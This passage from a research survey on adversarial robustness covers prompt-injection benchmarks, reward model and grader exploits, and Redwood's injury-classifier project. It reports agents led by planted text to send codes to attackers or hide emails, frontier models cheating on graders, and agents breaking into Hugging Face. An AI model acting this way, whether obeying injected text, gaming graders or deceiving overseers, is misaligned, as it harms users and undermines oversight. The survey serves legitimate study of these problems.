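An attack's reported success rate also depends on which attempts are counted. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public contest with about 272,000 attempts and 8,648 successes, or 3.2%. But contestants could try an attack privately before submitting it for judging, and they submitted only about 68,000. As a share of submissions, the success rate is 12.8%. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that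 many claims about which system is safer rest on comparing rates that measure different things.

### Hostile text in emails and files

Tests of prompt injection can often avoid relying on unreliable judges, because researchers can check what the agent did. In *AgentDojo* (2024), an agent does office work, banking, travel booking or team messaging in a simulated environment. The user might ask how many appointments he has today, while text planted in the environment tells the agent to email a security code to the attacker. A program then checks whether the agent sent the email. AgentDojo has 97 user tasks and 629 security tests. It had become a standard framework by 2025, according to *Simple Prompt Injection Attacks Can Leak Personal Data Observed by LLM Agents* (2025). Researchers can plug in their own agent designs, so the benchmark encourages work on the software around a model as well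 as on the model itself.

A fixed set of attacks soon goes out of date. Dziemian and colleagues note that new adaptive attacks have broken defences whose reported attack success rate was 0%. Gray Swan therefore holds repeated contests in which people attack the latest models in new scenarios. In the contest Dziemian and colleagues describe, 464 participants attacked 13 models across 41 scenarios. In most cases, they had to make the agent do something harmful and hide it from the user. For instance, an agent checking for urgent messages might mark an email about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of its summary.

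These rules favour the attacker, who sees the conversation so far and knows exactly which action to cause. The results are therefore better for comparing models than for predicting how often real attacks will succeed. Gray Swan held further rounds through August 2026, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026).

Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) gives these results on Gray Swan's benchmark from July.

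| Model | Attacker succeeds within 15 attempts |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% |

Scores also depend on whether the test covers a model alone or a whole product. In one of its own tests without safeguards, Anthropic measured an attack success rate of 3.7% against Opus 5 and 31.5% against Opus 4.8. Sonnet 5 had the lowest rate, 0.93%, although it came last of the four Claude models on Gray Swan's benchmark. When Opus 5 ran as a browser agent in Anthropic's own software, attacks failed in all 129 scenarios, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*.

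An injection can do damage even when the agent doesn't carry out the attacker's instruction. *INFUSE* (2026) found that agents obeyed 19.6% of attacks on average, and it also measured how well they did their assigned tasks. GPT-4o-mini's score on those tasks fell from 77.5% to 62.6% when the material contained an injection.

### Tests of reward models and graders

RewardBench, the best-known early test of reward models, checks whether a model scores the better of two answers higher. Its successor, *RewardBench 2* (2025), mostly uses one good answer and three bad ones, so random guessing would be right a quarter of the time on those cases. Its 1,865 cases cover factual accuracy, mathematics, following precise instructions, safety and other topics.

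These tests measure accuracy on answers collected in advance. Suppose two reward models each choose correctly 95% of the time. One makes its mistakes on answers of nearly equal quality, while the other overrates every answer without punctuation. They get the same score, but a language model trained with the second may learn to drop its punctuation. *RewardBench 2* describes accuracy as necessary but not sufficient for good training results. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that, among the best reward models, higher scores on the original RewardBench correlated with worse results after training.

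*reWordBench* (2025) comes closer to testing robustness. It rewrites reward model inputs in 28 ways that should not change which answer is better, and some leading reward models did significantly worse than chance on the rewritten inputs. The paper also reports that training reward models to give paraphrases similar scores helped against other kinds of change. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) used the benchmark to test another training method. But reWordBench uses fixed rewrites and does not search for the one that most raises a bad answer's score.

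RobustJudge tests 15 deliberate attacks and seven defences on 12 language model judges, and changing a judge's instructions alone could shift its robustness by up to 40 percentage points, according to *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026).

Graders for agents can be exploited too. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) reports an audit of 1,860 tasks in which three frontier models tried to cheat without seeing the grading code. They found exploits in 22% of the tasks, and in 47 of the 89 tasks in Terminal Bench 2.0, a popular test of agents.

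In *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026) repaired such graders automatically. One model looked for exploits, another patched the grader, and a third checked that honest solutions still passed. On KernelBench, a coding benchmark, this cut the success rate of publicly known exploits from 62% to zero. A grader repaired with the weaker Gemini 3 Flash also withstood attacks by Claude Opus 4.7, which had succeeded 61% of the time before the repairs. On Terminal Bench, Gemini 3.1 Pro still exploited the graders 17% of the time after repairs, down from 39%.

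*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) instead measures whether agents cheat when they can. It plants a known shortcut in each task and records whether the agent uses it. An honest agent could get a perfect score even if its grader were easy to fool.

### Why tests of refusal are more common

Rough counts suggest that benchmarks for attacks on language models are more common than benchmarks for reward models or reward hacking. In early 2024, Mazeika and colleagues found nine evaluation set-ups, all for automated attacks on language models. Within about two months of JailbreakBench's first release, ten papers had used its materials, including Google's report on Gemini 1.5. In contrast, *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* identified only one earlier benchmark of reward models in October 2024, and *Hack-Verifiable Environments* still described benchmarks of reward hacking as scarce in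 May 2026.

Testing jailbreaks is faster and cheaper than testing reward models, which explains part of the difference. Souly and colleagues could test a dozen jailbreaks on all 313 of their requests in about 15 minutes for less than a dollar. To test a reward model comparably, researchers have to train a language model against it and then check independently whether the answers are actually good. Companies also let the public query their chatbots but seldom their reward models.

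Researchers can also agree more easily on what counts as a robustness failure. HarmBench, JailbreakBench and StrongREJECT could all draw on AI companies' usage policies, which already listed what models should refuse to do. No such list exists for overseers, and the hardest cases are those where people can't recognize a bad answer.

Demand probably mattered as well. Mazeika and colleagues cite concern about malicious use among regulators and industry leaders, and a published jailbreak embarrasses a company in a way a faulty reward model does not. Even so, not all companies publish comparable tests of visible failures. According to VentureBeat, a technology news site, Anthropic's May 2026 safety report on Claude Opus 4.8 gave prompt injection results for four kinds of use, while OpenAI and Meta published results for one each and Google for none. None of these reasons implies that refusal matters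 more to safety than sound overseers do.

### What a test of exploitable overseers would need

Gleave's argument concerns what happens when a model is trained hard against an overseer, so a benchmark for it would have to include that training. *Gaia2* (2026), which introduces a benchmark for agents, reports that when the benchmark's grader was used as a training reward, the agent learned to fill its answers with increasingly complex code, which confused the language model judging them. Adding a style check fixed the problem, as Greenblatt would have expected.

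*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) offers a suitable measure. Its judges award points for meeting particular criteria, and it tracks the points that a model newly gains as training proceeds:

$$\text{exploitation rate}=\frac{\text{newly gained points that were undeserved}}{\text{all newly gained points}}$$

A point counts as undeserved only if a stricter panel of judges unanimously agrees that it was. During training, the share of the judge's newly awarded points that were undeserved rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. The rise on medical questions was about the same for larger language models.

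A full benchmark would apply this measure to many overseers at several amounts of training and report when the true quality of the answers stops improving, as Gao and colleagues did with their gold reward model. It would also have to let developers correct the overseer, and to count the corrections, because Gleave and Greenblatt disagreed about whether that number stays manageable. It should include some tasks that are too hard for the overseer to judge unaided but whose answers the experimenters can check, such as long computer-verifiable proofs. Otherwise the benchmark would test only the cases where Greenblatt's remedy is most likely to work.

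## Two research communities and the problems they chose

Research on adversarial robustness draws on two communities that developed somewhat separately. One grew out of machine learning and computer security, and its members attack and defend existing systems. The other, the alignment community, worries mainly about future systems that might pursue the wrong goals. In 2022 Hendrycks and Woodside wrote that adversarial robustness was well known among machine learning researchers in general, while honest AI was well known among safety researchers. FAR.AI wrote in its 2023 agenda that people focused on existential risk had given robustness comparatively little attention.

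### Safety and security

The table shows tendencies, and plenty of researchers fit neither column neatly.

| | Adversarial machine learning | Alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Where people publish | Machine learning and computer security conferences | Machine learning conferences and online forums such as LessWrong and the Alignment Forum |
| Typical adversary | A person attacking the system from outside | Often nobody; sometimes the AI system itself |
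| Usual standard of success | Attackers who know the defence cannot break it | Better average behaviour or, for some, no catastrophic failures at all |
| Time horizon | Systems that exist now | Much more capable future systems |

Qi, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security*, trace the difference between the two fields to what each protects. Safety research tries to stop a system from harming the world, while security research protects the system from attackers. As a result, safety researchers often try to lower the average loss over a fixed set of cases, whereas security researchers try to lower the worst loss an attacker can cause, as in Mądry and colleagues' formula.

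If a chatbot gives a dangerous answer to one question in a million, customers who ask ten million ordinary questions will get about ten dangerous answers, which the company may accept. But an attacker who knows which question to ask will get a dangerous answer every time.

In security, one successful adaptive attack is usually enough to discredit a defence. Qi and colleagues think this standard can hide benefits. They cite a 2019 study by Hendrycks and Dietterich in which a defence that attackers had beaten still made image classifiers much more robust to common kinds of image damage.

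*AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) treats unintended harm as a safety problem and deliberate harm as a security problem. Its example is a message from Alice to Bob. If the line is noisy, Alice can attach a checksum, a short number computed from the message, and Bob can recompute it to see whether the message has changed. A 32-bit checksum misses random damage only about once in four billion cases. But someone who deliberately alters the message can attach a new checksum to match. To prevent that, Alice needs a code that depends on a secret key.

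Reward hacking is hard to classify because training exploits flaws in the reward much as an attacker would, but nobody intends harm. Lin and colleagues' definition makes it a safety problem, although many of the methods for dealing with it come from security. Researchers may underestimate it if they are used to thinking about noise, or overlook it if they are used to looking for a criminal.

These labels affect what gets funded. As Qi and colleagues point out, the NSF programme that Open Philanthropy helped pay for excluded "research on securing learning-enabled systems against adversaries", though it asked for robustness to extreme events. They also warn of confusion in international talks, since Chinese and Russian each use a single word for safety and security. American officials discussing nuclear cooperation had to specify which they meant. They could often share ways of preventing accidents,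 but information about security might expose weaknesses in their own systems.

### Carlini's warning to alignment researchers

Around 2024 Nicholas Carlini, who had spent years breaking published defences, gave alignment researchers a talk called *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, in which he presented his own field as a cautionary tale. He modestly introduced himself as a computer security person who probably knew less about alignment than almost anyone in the room, though he had co-written the 2021 roadmap that listed alignment as one of four main problems.

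Researchers who designed defences for image classifiers kept getting their evaluations wrong, even though these models should be easy to test. An attacker can find inputs that fool a classifier by following the gradient, which developers already compute to train the model. Ordinary software has no equivalent, so people have to find its bugs one by one.

Carlini demonstrated this on a defence that had appeared that year at IEEE S&P, which he called the top conference in computer security. The defended classifier labelled 92% of CIFAR-10 photographs correctly. When he ran the designers' own attack on a sample of them, accuracy rose to 100%. An attack should lower accuracy, so the rise showed that this one was going in the wrong direction. He reversed it by changing one character of the code, and accuracy fell to 5%.

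He didn't think the best work had gone well either. When AutoAttack came out in 2020, accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 had been rising steadily, and extrapolating the trend suggested it would reach around 90% by the time of his talk, but it had levelled off. After more than 9,000 papers, classifiers could still mistake a slightly altered picture of a cat, which any five-year-old would recognize, for guacamole.

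Carlini thought alignment researchers had set themselves a harder problem. Researchers can easily check whether a classifier has labelled a cat correctly, but nobody can write down a formula for whether an answer explains how to build a bomb. Attackers therefore search for a prompt that achieves a substitute goal, such as making the model begin its answer with "Sure, here is how to build a bomb". If the search fails, a different prompt might still work. The search is also harder, because words cannot change by tiny amounts as pixel values can. He expected researchers to publish claims of robustness that nobody could check.

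Adam Gleave asked whether text might be easier to defend than images, and Carlini agreed that it might. By his rough figures, an attacker can adjust a million numbers in an image, while a text might have a thousand words, each chosen from 100,000 possibilities. That still allows 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ different texts, too many to check one by one. Carlini said he could tell within two days whether a defence for images worked, but he doubted that anyone could do the same for a language model.

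He advised his audience to avoid any plan that required solving adversarial examples. Gleave had reached much the same conclusion in 2023, when he favoured alignment methods that still work even if their helper systems can be exploited.

Testing has improved since then, notably through Anthropic's contests with cash prizes. The contests give good evidence of how hard a system is to break, but they take much more work than the two days Carlini spent, and they cannot show that no attack exists.

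### Redwood's injury project

Redwood Research had tried to solve a version of this problem in 2021 and 2022. Its researchers worried less about hackers than about a future misaligned AI that might behave well throughout training and then, on some rare occasion after release, do something catastrophic. They wanted to learn how to train a system that would never fail.

In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) used injuries in fiction as a simple stand-in for catastrophe. A language model read three sentences of fan fiction and was supposed to write a fourth without injuring any character. A second model, the classifier, estimated the chance that the new sentence described an injury or made an existing one worse. The system kept proposing sentences until the classifier accepted one.

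The classifier first learned from about 166,000 examples that contractors had labelled. The team then added examples from three kinds of attack:

- Contractors wrote 1,492 examples by hand, trying to get injuries past the classifier.
- GPT-3 paraphrased the handwritten examples to make another 12,514.
- Contractors made 4,904 more by editing existing injury scenes, using a tool that highlighted the words with the most influence on the classifier and suggested replacements that would lower its score.

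Unlike attackers in the standard image problem, the contractors could write anything, including sentences the story model would almost never produce. Ziegler and colleagues allowed this partly for convenience, but they said their main reason was that powerful misaligned systems might one day try to get past their filters, so training should expose every weakness.

Adversarial training made the classifier harder to fool. In the final version of the paper, Ziegler and colleagues report that contractors using the tool needed an average of 13 minutes to fool the original classifier and 26 minutes to fool the fully trained one. Without the tool, the time rose from 20 minutes to 44. This is progress, but a filter that someone can defeat in half an hour is still far from one that never fails.

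Adversarial training made no measurable difference to failures on ordinary stories. The original classifier had already reduced the share of sentences with injuries from 2.4% to about 0.003% by accepting only those it scored as very safe. On 100,000 ordinary examples, about 2,400 of which contained injuries, the original and final classifiers each missed two injuries. With so few misses, the test could not have detected even a halving of the failure rate.

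### What Redwood thought had gone wrong

In September 2022, Redwood Research published *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project*, in which the team said that the tone of its first announcement had been too positive and that the project had "produced much less alignment progress than we hoped". After about 40 minutes, one member had found a passage in which a man's eyes exploded and he died instantly, and the classifier had put the chance of an injury in it at 0.10%.

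The team blamed several of its own choices. It had told contractors to get the classifier's score as low as possible while still describing an injury, so they mostly wrote borderline cases. One typical example only hinted that somebody's throat had been slit the day before. The classifier therefore got little training on blatant injuries. The team had also updated the classifier only once while contractors were using the tool, so the contractors could repeat tricks that worked.

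The classifier may also have learned to recognize the contractors' style instead of the injuries. That would explain why it resisted their attacks better without necessarily becoming more robust to other attacks. And it may have been too small to learn much from the attacks. At an ordinary cut-off of 50%, it classified more than 99% of the edited scenes in a validation set as harmless, though most were harmful.

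Redwood Research also criticized the task because a classifier could fail just by not understanding that a sentence implied an injury. A bigger model would make this mistake less often, but that would teach researchers little about alignment. Redwood wanted later experiments to study catastrophes that only a competent system could cause, such as hacking its own data centre and feeding the operators false readings. Redwood was encouraged that a system capable of this should also be able to learn not to do it. Open Philanthropy used a similar criterion in 2025, when it limited its jailbreak topic to competent violations.

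The team next turned to simple tasks that a computer could check, which gave faster results than working with contractors. Its questions included how often a model needs updating and whether training against weak attacks protects it from strong ones. The team still considered adversarial training one of the most promising approaches, and thought its own mistakes made the project poor evidence about what a better-run attempt could achieve. By January 2024, however, Redwood was publishing Greenblatt's plan for preventing misuse even if models remained easy to trick. The injury project may have encouraged this shift, though monitoring also had its own advantages.

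### Counting papers

In *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety*, Toner and Acharya (2022) of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology measured how much researchers had published on robustness and two other safety topics. They took groups of papers linked by citations and read a sample from each group to estimate how many of its papers were really about the topic. The last column below uses their estimates.

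| Topic | Papers in the groups | Papers on the topic (estimate) |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness | 6,154 | 5,600 |
| Interpretability | 5,004 | 4,200 |
| Reward learning | 4,039 | 2,500 to 2,900 |

(The range for reward learning reflects two different sets of estimates in the study.)

Toner and Acharya define robustness research as work on systems that generally seem to work well but fail in certain circumstances, whether or not somebody causes the failure. Yet 4,406 of the robustness papers were in a single group that dealt almost entirely with adversarial examples. This is partly because they searched for the phrase "adversarial example" but not for "distributional shift", which researchers use in many other areas of machine learning. The count is therefore better evidence that there was a lot of adversarial research than that researchers neglected accidental failures.

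Toner and Acharya raised the possibility that the prestige of adversarial examples may have led researchers to neglect related problems. They also found that much of the work on reward learning had aims other than safety, such as making robots respond better to individual users, so a paper's topic is weak evidence of why its authors chose it.

They also found a group of 1,268 papers on the risks and future of AI, less than a third the size of the group on adversarial examples. Counts like these understate the alignment community's output, because much of it appears on forums.

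A more recent survey includes forum posts. *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025*, the third annual edition, comes from Arb Research, a research consultancy. It covers technical work meant to stop future AI systems from having large unintended effects, and leaves out misuse. It has no heading for adversarial robustness. Its "goal robustness" heading includes work on preventing systems from exploiting a badly specified goal and on making them settle for good enough results instead of maximizing a score. Here are some of its counts of papers and posts:

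| Area | Outputs listed for 2025 |
|---|---|
| Attacks on current models to see what they do | 57 |
| Sparse coding, a method of interpreting a model's internal activity | 44 |
| AI control | 22 |
| Unlearning | 18 |
| Safety of reinforcement learning | 11 |
| Safeguards against jailbreaks, prompt injection and other harmful behaviour | 6 |
| Defences against poisoned data | 3 |

The review lists more papers about attacks on current models than about any other area. Alignment researchers seem to have adopted the security community's attack methods more readily than its work on defences. The gap is probably smaller than it looks, because the review leaves out misuse and so will miss many papers on safeguards.

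The numbers are also rough. The reviewers spent only about two hours on each area, and a reader reported that one entry listed papers under titles that did not exist. The numbers don't measure effort either. The main method companies use to align their models is to adjust them according to what they produce. The reviewers estimate that more than 500 people work on this method, but list only 18 research outputs for it.

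### Jailbreaks as common ground

In 2021, before chatbots became popular, a workshop on security and safety at ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, called for more collaboration between the two communities. From 2023, jailbreaks gave them a shared problem. Safety researchers had championed the training that makes chatbots refuse harmful requests, and security researchers showed how easily people could get around it.

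Researchers did not immediately agree that jailbreaks mattered. Critics pointed out that a jailbroken chatbot's instructions for building a bomb were naive and impractical. Qi and colleagues answer that a broken safeguard is a security failure even if the instructions are useless, and that studying it now prepares researchers for models whose answers will be dangerous. Carlini had similarly argued that nobody gains anything by making an image classifier label a cat as guacamole, but that the error points to a fault that could matter elsewhere. The argument for studying these failures now holds only if lessons from weak models apply to stronger ones.

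Some researchers now work in both fields. Edoardo Debenedetti worked on JailbreakBench and is one of Qi's co-authors. The online version of Arb's survey, *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025*, lists him among the people working on safeguards. It also lists Mrinank Sharma and Meg Tong, whose names come first on Anthropic's 2025 paper on constitutional classifiers. Mądry and Kolter, both known for their work on robustness, have taken part in alignment funding programmes.

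George Pappas and Hamed Hassani at the University of Pennsylvania want to apply insights from adversarial machine learning to AI safety. The university's *Robust Machine Learning* lists the challenge of formally defining problems such as hallucination and existential risk, which is close to the difficulty Carlini had warned about.

Alignment researchers and organizations have moved towards security as well. FAR.AI, whose 2023 agenda was mainly about exploitable helpers, was ranking companies' models by their resistance to jailbreaks in July 2026. The following month Greenblatt and two co-authors published their investigation of the OpenAI agents that had broken into Hugging Face. The intrusion was a conventional security problem for Hugging Face and a case of misaligned behaviour for OpenAI. It is also hard to classify by intent, because the agents attacked deliberately but no person had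 told them to.

The communities still have different standards. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* classifies safeguards against jailbreaks as work on the "average case". A security researcher would find this odd, because people who attack a filter look for its worst case. But alignment researchers who expect a hostile AI have often been stricter than security researchers. Redwood, for example, called its project a disappointment even though it had doubled the time attackers needed.

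### Beliefs, convenience and products

Redwood's project is the best evidence that beliefs about AI risk shaped what researchers did. Its researchers paid people to write and label thousands of stories, although they could have studied tiny changes to photographs, which a computer can generate and score. They chose the stories because they thought a misaligned AI would not limit itself to tiny changes.

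Beliefs about alignment explain the growth of the wider field less well. According to Toner and Acharya, there were almost no robustness papers before 2014, and the number began to rise sharply around 2017. The 2021 roadmap and Open Philanthropy's university grants came too late to have caused this. Earlier safety arguments, such as OpenAI's post of February 2017, may have attracted some people. But adversarial examples were also a striking discovery, and researchers could study them with a standard set of images and an automatic score, so they had good reasons to work on them even if they had no view about alignment.

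Laws may also steer research. Toner and Acharya suggest that Europe's 2016 privacy law may have encouraged European work on interpretability, because it seemed to give people a right to an explanation of automated decisions. Liability law could instead discourage work on robustness. Qi and colleagues note that an American company might be liable for harm if its model had no safeguards, but perhaps not if it followed best practice and a user got around its safeguards. Since there is no settled standard for resisting attacks, a company may gain more legal protection from having a safeguard than from making it strong.

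Companies' reports on their own models suggest similar priorities. Qi and colleagues searched a 2023 report on one of Meta's language models and found the word "safety" 299 times and "security" five times, never in connection with attacks on AI. A company can show ordinary customers fewer offensive answers without making its model resistant to a determined attacker.

The strongest sign that products influenced both communities is that both began studying jailbreaks. Researchers had known for a decade that trained models were easy to fool, and the main arguments about exploitable reward functions dated from 2016. But few people studied how chatbots refuse requests until 2023, when millions of people were using chatbots and anyone could try to jailbreak one.
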